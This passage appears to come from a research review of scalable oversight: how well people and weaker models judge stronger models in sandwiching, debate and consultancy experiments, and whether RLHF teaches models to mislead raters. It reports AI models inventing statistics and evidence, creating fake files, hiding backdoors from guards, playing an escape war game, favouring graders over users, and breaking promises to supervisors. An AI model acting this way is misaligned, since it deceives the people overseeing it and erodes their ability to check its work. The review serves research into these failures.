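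After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same thing happened in the second of the study's two waves, when they could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose more when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

The version that appeared at the AAAI conference, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), quotes some of the participants' explanations, including two for answers that were wrong. One participant, who had a question about hearsay, decided that the evidence was admissible because it met several exceptions to the rule, and added that they "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". Another found nothing to contradict the model's answer about a medical condition and took this to mean that the model was right.

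Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A more charitable explanation is that the participants may never have come across evidence against the model. Finding no problem with an answer is a good reason to believe it if the search would probably have revealed one, so a layperson who doesn't know where to look learns much less from finding nothing than a lawyer does. The study doesn't show whether the participants dismissed evidence against the model or never found it, and the remedies would differ.

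The researchers also recruited ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They got 73% right, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and the worst two got 50% and 58%. Most people who saw the answers scored close to the model's own 75%, as one would expect if they mostly followed it. Seeing the model's answer may therefore lower good researchers' scores and raise poor ones', though ten people are too few to be sure.

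### Questions that defeat a search engine

The people in this small group had only a search engine, and they scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. GPQA's questions are meant to prevent this. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes them as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". The skilled non-experts had web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, but scored only 34%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The experts scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for problems they identified in retrospect.

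Someone who knew the answer to about 12% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 34%. By the same calculation, Recchia and colleagues' ten researchers found the answer to about 46% of their questions. How much the web helps a non-expert evidently depends a great deal on the question.

GPQA's validators, though, answered the questions themselves rather than checking someone else's answer. A model's answer would have given them particular claims to look up, which could have helped them or misled them, as happened to the freelancers in Study 2. The questions are also much harder for non-experts than most of what people ask chatbots. The 198 questions in the Diamond set are especially hard for them, because the set keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

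When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond set, so experts could score much higher than the model. GPT-6 Astra now answers nearly all of the questions correctly, so experts can barely outscore it. Researchers can still use the answer key, but they can no longer assume that an individual expert knows more than the model whose work he is grading.

### Finding the actual mistake

An overseer can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, such as disliking its tone or suspecting a step that was correct. This still counts as a catch, but it gives little reason to think he would catch the next error.

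*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and Lojban. Each contains worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, and experts recorded the mistake in most of the flawed ones. The researchers asked several models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. They also tested human experts on some of the datasets.

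| Share of mistakes correctly identified | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | 40% | 26% |

Recognising that a solution was flawed was easier than identifying the mistake. On the GPQA solutions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but it was worse at finding what was wrong. The last row of the table shows the hardest case, in which the arguments reached the right verdict on a piece of code for the wrong reasons. An overseer who checked only the conclusions would have no reason to object to these arguments, and both models and programmers often missed the faulty reasoning.

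The medical result is more worrying for sandwiching, which depends on experts to grade the outcome. But the 34% comes from one clinician, measured against a standard drawn from several clinicians' views. On the surgery sentences, a majority vote of three clinicians did about as well as the best model. The researchers also used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions of a mistake matched, and it may have favoured descriptions in a model's style. Models or experts deliberately inserted some of the mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

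None of these comparisons involved non-experts. If a clinician working alone can find only a third of the mistakes in a set of medical answers, a patient would presumably find fewer.

### Saying "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, people had to choose an answer. In real life, an overseer who doesn't know enough to judge can decline to, but a model's advice seems to make people much less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this with difficult questions about films. In a first experiment with 314 participants, people without access to AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask an AI tool hardly ever did. A later experiment with 812 people added payment for accuracy, and the advice still made people less willing to decline. It also nearly doubled their confidence.

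*The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper about how AI affects the way workers gain expertise, describes an experiment in which AI advice appeared automatically. With the advice, the share of people declining to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, people with AI advice got 9% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

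Accuracy fell so far that much of the advice was almost certainly wrong, so we can't infer from these figures how people would do with a model that is usually right. The figures are still relevant to factual knowledge, because film trivia requires almost no reasoning. People who would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know accepted the model's answer instead.

### Honest errors and multiple-choice questions

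In Bowman and colleagues' experiment and both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, the model was trying to give the right answer. (In Recchia's Study 1, it also wrote arguments for both sides, but participants knew this.) It made mistakes where its knowledge or reasoning was inadequate, whether or not the participant could have noticed the mistake. The rate at which people catch such honest errors doesn't measure how often a model would succeed if it picked its lies as carefully as the dishonest version of model B. Debate researchers have tested people against models instructed to defend wrong answers, but those models couldn't choose which questions to lie about.

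The experiments also don't isolate the effect of knowledge. The replication of the 2022 experiment used a stronger model, which probably differed from the first in more than its knowledge. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare how similar people do on the same questions with two models that differ only in the facts they have learned.

Multiple-choice questions make an overseer's job easier because the right answer is always among the options. The man with the hearsay question had no list of options from which he could learn that the rule had changed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) uses a format closer to ordinary fact-checking, in which people rate the accuracy of individual AI-written sentences, some with help from an AI assistant. But someone who rates sentences one at a time is still unlikely to notice what an answer has left out.

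Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried sandwiching on a more open-ended task, writing the requirements for a website. Their system breaks the task into small decisions. For each one, the user picks or ranks a few options, and can also say that he doesn't know or doesn't care. In a comparison where one model played the user and another did the grading, the requirements GPT-5 wrote with this system covered 67% of what the user wanted, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The researchers also tested the system with some human users.

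The user in this task may know little about software, but he knows what he wants from the website, and the model has to get that information from him. He can reject a design that isn't what he had in mind, even if he couldn't have written it himself. Knowing what he wants helps much less with a factual question, because a false answer can look exactly like the one he was hoping for.

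## Experiments with debates, single advisers and weaker judges

Most experiments in which an expert deliberately defends a wrong answer compare debate with *consultancy*. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the consultant, but nobody else points out what the consultant has left out.

### Hiding the story from the judge

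In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created a knowledge gap by letting the experts read a QuALITY story and hiding it from the judge. They used science fiction so that general knowledge would help little. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

The experts could back up their claims with quotations. A debater's turn was at most 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow. A dishonest debater could skip an awkward passage or read too much into a harmless one, but he couldn't pass off an invented passage as genuine. His opponent could also quote the passage he had skipped.

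The man with the hearsay question has nothing this reliable. Suppose two models debate in front of him, and one quotes the old Rule 801 while the other quotes the amended rule. Software could confirm that both quotations are genuine by finding each in a published copy of the rules, but he would still have to work out which copy was current.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment and acknowledges this limit. The paper notes that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. It adds that stronger models may have knowledge that is hard to cite or to check with any tool.

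Hiding a story from the judge also guarantees that the honest debater has the evidence, whereas two copies of one model might both have missed the amendment.

### Two experts or one

Michael and colleagues used people as experts, mostly from New York University's debate team, because they wanted debaters more skilled than the models of 2023. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive.

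| Share of questions the judge got right | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 as expert, human judges | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo as expert, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo as expert and judge | 76% | 54% | 48% |

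Debate helped judges in three of the four comparisons. The exception was GPT-4 in 2023, which argued poorly in both formats and kept repeating quotations.

The last row best isolates the effect of missing information, because the experts and the judge were the same model and only the experts could read the story. When the judge could read it too, it got 92.5% right. With a consultant's help it got 54%, only slightly more than it got alone. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the judge's accuracy with no help and its accuracy with the story.

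Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, for a catch rate of 60%. Michael and colleagues also asked judges for probabilities and scored them by a rule that penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who said 50-50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24, of which 0.15 to 0.2 was a penalty for taking more rounds. Even without that penalty, they would have scored no better than −1. They were right 74% of the time, so they can only have scored this badly by being very sure of some wrong answers.

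Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge often suspected there was more to find and asked for it. But if nothing turned up, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online and found nothing against them were in the same position.

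Much of debate's advantage in these experiments may come from the verified quotations rather than the arguments. Most of the human judges said they relied mainly on quotations. When Khan and colleagues tested a model judge, it was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only the arguments.

### More persuasive consultants

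Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, mainly by changing how many versions of an argument they could choose from. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants, because the extra choice helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, leaving more room for improvement at defending wrong ones.

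The judge's accuracy fell when the consultant's argument was the best of 16 rather than the only one it wrote. The consultant had read the same story and learned the same facts in both cases, so the knowledge gap stayed the same size.

The experiment with human experts supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 had access to the same stories as the human consultants, but judges caught 87% of the wrong answers it defended, compared with 60% of those that people defended. GPT-4's training to be honest may have made it unusually bad at lying, and each figure comes from only a few dozen sessions. Still, having facts that the judges lacked was not enough for GPT-4 to deceive them reliably.

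The information gap between the consultant and the judge also mattered. In these experiments, the consultant could deceive the judge by withholding passages only because the judge hadn't read them, and the consultant's skill affected how often this worked.

### When nothing is hidden

Consultancy is easy to beat, because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than when they answer alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using models in every role and nine sets of questions. Three sets came with a text that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included MMLU and GPQA, the judge could read everything the debaters could, so it was at a disadvantage only when it was a weaker model than they were.

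When a text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though giving the judge the text helped more. On the five sets that had neither a hidden text nor images, the gains mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did about the same. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

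Some of the judges' mistakes had little to do with facts. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. They also read 12 misjudged debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Six of those mistakes came from ambiguous questions, and only one debate was impossible to settle without outside information.

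They also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, which is closer to how people use chatbots. On the five sets without texts or images, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges were about as likely to agree with it when it was wrong as when it was right, so they caught few of its errors. Judges caught more errors when researchers had assigned the consultant the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a strong model makes its own mistakes on questions that are harder than average.

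If they are right, this is evidence for model B's assumption that a better-informed model's remaining errors are harder to catch. In *open debate*, one debater picks its answer and the other has to oppose it. Adding this opponent helped judges catch many more of the wrong choices, though they also rejected more of the right ones.

Two later studies used human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19, which are closer to background knowledge than a story's plot. Some judges held mainstream views and others were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Overall, the judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

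*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. Human judges benefited from the debates. Among model judges that the researchers hadn't primed with a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 and the open-source models got worse.

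The human judges presumably had the largest knowledge gap with the debaters, so a large gap can't be what stopped the weaker models from benefiting. Those models may have lacked the skill to evaluate the arguments. A judge who lacks facts but reasons well may get more from a debate than one who also reasons poorly.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) dropped the rule that somebody must defend a wrong answer. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the solution is right. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

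The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into another. The judge could see everything the other models saw. The measure of success was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
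|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | no significant gain | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | no significant gain | 67% | 53% |

For the three pairs that benefited, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected nearly the same share of correct solutions as before. A proposer's explanation makes a judge more likely to approve the solution, whether or not it is correct. The critic gave the judge a specific reason to reject it, such as an input on which the program would fail.

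Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, this share fell when a critic was added, and the judges tended to summarise what each side had said.

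The experiment covered only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show how much each condition matters. But a large difference in ability did not by itself prevent debate from helping. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it still gained 14 points from debate.

The hearsay question could easily meet the first condition, since a critic with knowledge of the amendment would be better than the man at spotting the outdated rule. The second would be harder to meet because he can't run the rule on a test input. He would have to find an authoritative copy and check its date. If he had only one model's claim that the rule had changed and another's that it hadn't, he would have no way to choose between them. Perhaps this is why Recchia and colleagues' participants, who had nothing to check the arguments against,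 gained so little from reading an argument for each side.

Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. For the pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it saw the full debate or only the opening statements. Exchanges this short are a weak test of obfuscated arguments, which a debater builds up over many steps. Longer debates may be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that letting the first debater reply to the second recovered much of the accuracy lost by using a weaker judge.

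### Rhetoric with the evidence held fixed

A judge with access to all the relevant evidence can still side with the wrong debater. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge models' debates about detective stories. One model accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same story and could not invent facts.

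The researchers wrote 68 debates about four stories. Each story had one plain version and 16 in which one side used a rhetorical device. These devices included adding jargon, arguing at greater length, relying on a fallacy, and returning to a point from the opening to reinforce first impressions. The side using the device was right in some debates and wrong in others. Each participant judged one debate.

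On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a device, and those who did were less likely than the others to choose that side.

This is evidence about rhetoric, not about the effect of greater knowledge, because neither debater had facts that the other lacked. It also doesn't fully isolate rhetoric. The longer arguments, which had the largest estimated effect, included an extra supporting reason, though it came from the same story.

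The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues first tested each debate on six model judges. They kept it only if the rhetorical device won over at least one judge and put off none, and they rewrote the debates that failed. Training a model to win debates would select for persuasive arguments in a similar way, so the figure may be more relevant to training than to everyday use.

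Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four mysteries kept the same speaking order in every version, and the side accusing the culprit spoke first in two of them. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but those two mysteries may have been easier to solve.

### What happens as the gap grows

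So far, the gap between expert and judge has mostly been fixed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as it widens, using Elo, the rating system from chess. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. If an overseer's rating is *D* points below its opponent's, its predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)), which is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the overseer is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 behind.

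Models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with misbehavior. The first was debate, with the judge as the Guard. In the second, Houdini hid a backdoor (a fault that a particular input triggers) in a program, and the Guard inspected the code. The third was the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer among them, and the fourth was a war game about an AI trying to escape from its developer.

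Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Guard's general rating was 400 points below Houdini's.

The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the war game, and they generally fall as the gap widens. A judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, so debate did hardly better than chance at this gap. Random play almost never wins the other games, so their lower percentages are not directly comparable with debate's. The estimates are also optimistic, because they assume a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model, is used whenever that would work better than a single check.

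Oversight can get worse as the capability gap between debaters and judges grows, even if no single deception becomes harder to spot. In the debates on TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading judges when they debated, so low accuracy there reflects weak judges more than strong debaters.

In the backdoor game, more capable models won more often as Houdini, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The Guard was about as likely to catch a working backdoor written by a strong model as one written by a weak model.

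### Larger agents and smaller judges

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, found a clearer decline in accuracy. They had each of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, judge records of tasks carried out by all four. In half of the records the agent had been deceptive, for example by creating a fake file instead of admitting that it couldn't get the real one. The judges classified 78% to 85% of the records correctly when the agent was the smallest model, and 62% to 71% when it was the largest.

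Their own method did much better, scoring 91% to 96% for every size of agent. A model picks out simple facts from the record, and a logic program checks whether those facts satisfy the rules. In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for no more than $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but books the hotel from March 15 and a flight that lands on March 16. A judge reading the whole record might miss the one-day difference, but the logic program will catch it if the dates it receives are correct.

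The record contains everything needed to find this mistake. The outdated answer about hearsay would pass this kind of check, because its conclusion does follow from the rule it states.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the model judges' decline to larger agents producing more convincing fabrications. But on two other sets of tasks, they found that elaborate deceptions with fabricated evidence were easier to detect than simple omissions because they left more traces, which makes this explanation less obvious. The correct labels came from a vote among three leading models, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel, which may also have made more mistakes about the larger agents.

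### Whether size stands for knowledge

The larger agents knew more than the smaller ones, but they probably also reasoned and wrote better, and any of these advantages could help keep a judge from detecting a fake file. A Chatbot Arena rating reflects knowledge even less directly than model size does, since people may vote for an answer because they like its style.

The tasks also differ in how much factual knowledge they require. Finding a backdoor or spotting a liar in Mafia takes hardly any, while TruthfulQA depends on it much more. On TruthfulQA, stronger debaters had no more success with judges than weaker ones. But each debate was between copies of the same model, so any advantage from knowing more would have gone to both sides.

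A comparison in *FormalJudge* is more direct evidence against a knowledge gap as the cause. Zhou and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.5, which almost certainly knows more than any of the Qwen agents, to judge the same kind of deception. Its accuracy still fell from 71% with the smallest agent to 63% with the largest. Opus didn't know less than the agents, so something else about the larger agents' records must have made them harder to classify. But Opus oddly scored lower on the smallest agent than the much weaker Qwen judges did, which suggests that the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

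A stronger model may also be more useful to the overseer. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues, who found in 2022 that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Testing a large model against a small judge, with no critic, captures only the first effect.

Researchers could use hidden stories to test the effect of knowledge separately, by keeping the judge and the consultant the same and varying how much of the story the consultant had read. If judges accepted more wrong answers from a consultant who had read the whole story than from one who had read half, the extra knowledge would be the likely cause. None of these studies made that comparison. The result could also be the opposite, because a consultant who has read the whole story has more information it might accidentally reveal when the judge asks questions.

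## Experiments that train a model on the approval of a less informed judge

In a debate experiment, a judge's decision to accept a wrong answer doesn't change the model that wrote it. But RLHF trains the model on judges' approval, so if judges keep making the same mistake, the model learns to exploit it.

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a model can argue for either, plainly or with polish. A rater who knows nothing about the subject approves 50% of plain arguments and 70% of polished ones, whichever answer they support. Training on this rater's approval makes the arguments more polished but not more accurate, because arguing for the right answer earns no extra approval. After training, the rater rejects 30% of wrong answers instead of 50%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the subject.

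Now suppose the rater has the relevant facts. She approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and polish raises either rate by 5 percentage points. Switching from a wrong answer to the right one raises approval by 70 points, so training mostly pushes the model towards being right. But if the model can't work out which answer is right, it can still improve only the polish.

### More convincing, but no more accurate

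Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. For each QuALITY question, a model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. For each programming problem in APPS, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

Training used automated rewards rather than live human ratings. On QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on human judgements from Khan and colleagues' experiment and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. On APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that people check programs in a similar way, with two or three simple tests.

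People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. On QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. They could consult the story, but reading it all takes 15 minutes or more. On APPS, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before | All judgements that were mistaken, after |
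|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The rate of false acceptances rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS, while the models' accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

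Both versions made up evidence on QuALITY, but people found the later version's evidence more convincing. In one case, the later version backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The later version also argued more consistently, whereas the earlier one sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

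On APPS, the later version wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator thought of. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made its error easy to find. This fits Bowkis and colleagues' argument that training on approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest.

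As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being right. Accuracy improved and false acceptances rose much less, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make errors more convincing. On QuALITY, though, this reward didn't depend on the argument, and the arguments stayed so weak that people often chose "unsure". So the control removed the reward for persuasive writing as well as the judge's ignorance.

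### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that much of this result may come from major bugs. They had planned to build on the experiment but noticed that their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the code for QuALITY. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories, it judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked the information needed to answer the question.

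In most cases, then, the model could only guess and make its guess sound good. Chandna and colleagues say the paper doesn't mention these features of the setup. An appendix does list the training inputs, which don't include the story, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

They repeated the experiment with the full story available to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 can't take in such long texts, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions to resemble Khan and colleagues'. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate.

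To test how much the stories contributed to this, the researchers shortened and hid them again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing stories explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but they weren't enough on their own to cause that pattern.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, the one on QuALITY with the general reward model, and they had no human evaluators. In their rerun, the model gave fewer wrong answers, but nobody measured how many of the remaining wrong answers people would accept. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have learned to make its wrong answers more convincing.

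The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on APPS, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they deliberately chose flawed reward models. They argue that people with little time can't check a long text either, and that earlier debate experiments also hid the story from the judge. They add that they never instructed, trained or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive people, and that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in those earlier experiments had verified quotations and, in debates, an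 opponent to expose a false claim, while the reward model had neither.

Both sides accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but they disagree about whether this experiment shows that happening under ordinary conditions. The critics have the better case on QuALITY, because a developer who wanted accurate answers about a text would normally let the model read it.

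### Who was missing the information

A model evidently doesn't have to know more than its overseers to mislead them. In the QuALITY experiment, the human evaluators had access to the whole story, while the model had worked from about a tenth of it. After RLHF, they still accepted most of its wrong answers, because they had little time and the model had learned to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues' two reruns differed only in access to the stories, so they show how much that access affects accuracy. But the model and the reward model both had the stories in one rerun and both lacked them in the other, so the difference in accuracy could come from either one. Neither team tested the combination closest to the worry about factual knowledge, in which the model has the full story and the reward model doesn't. Such a model could find the right answer but would get no extra reward for giving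 it, unless true answers happened to be easier to argue for.

Because the stories were shortened, the model also usually lacked the information to identify the right answer, so most of its wrong answers were honest errors or fabrications rather than deception. Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it was hardly better than chance on a model trained with RLHF. The shortened stories may help explain this result, because a model that can't tell its answer is wrong has no knowledge of the error for a probe to detect.

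### When the student knows more than the teacher

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied models that did know more than their supervisors. They had a weak model pick the more harmless reply in each pair, then trained a stronger model on those choices. They wanted to know whether the stronger model would behave well on pairs the weak one understood and badly on the rest.

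A model counted as knowing the answer to a pair if, after training on correct labels, it chose the right reply with at least 75% confidence. The strong model then received a second aim that conflicted with harmlessness, through an extra reward for harmful choices in some runs and training on examples of helpfulness in others. The conflict made it fail on some pairs that it would otherwise have got right. The *deception score* is the share of these new failures that fell on pairs the strong model knew and the weak one didn't.

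In the first set of tests, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The scores rose as the difference in capability grew. Some increase is expected even without deception, because a stronger model knows more pairs that its supervisor doesn't. If such pairs made up 30% of the total and failures were spread randomly across all pairs, the score would be about 0.3. With the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the share of such pairs, and they concluded that stronger models were probably more inclined to deceive.

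A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels have the least influence on pairs it is unsure about. If it is 95% confident that one reply is more harmless, its label pushes the strong model firmly toward that reply. If it is only 55% confident, the label has a weak effect, and a small reward for the opposite choice can outweigh it. The failures would then be concentrated where the supervisor is unsure, even if the strong model could not predict where that was.

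The pattern remained in a second set of tests, where the strong model was shown which reply its supervisor had chosen but not how confident the supervisor was. It also remained when the researchers kept only labels that were both confident and correct. They took this as a sign that strong models can infer their supervisors' limits in some deeper way. But without the doubtful labels, the strong model gets no direct training on the pairs its supervisor doesn't know, so its behaviour on those pairs would still be the easiest to change.

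The score therefore isn't a measure of deception as defined here. But even if the failures had an innocent cause, they would still occur where an overseer couldn't see them. Putting a model of intermediate strength between the weak supervisor and the strong model lowered the scores somewhat, perhaps because the intermediate model knew some of the pairs that the weak supervisor didn't.

Most of these models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters in the main tests. More recently, researchers have directly examined whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its judge rewards.

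### Siding with the grader

Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning with a *grader*, an automated process that scores a model's outputs, for example by running tests on its code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. This is hard to see from the outside because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

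To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users', researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that users preferred double ones. They taught another copy the reverse. If both copies use the quotation marks the grader supposedly prefers, the model puts the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

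The researchers tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the model's responses increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

They then did the same with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its work.

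| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

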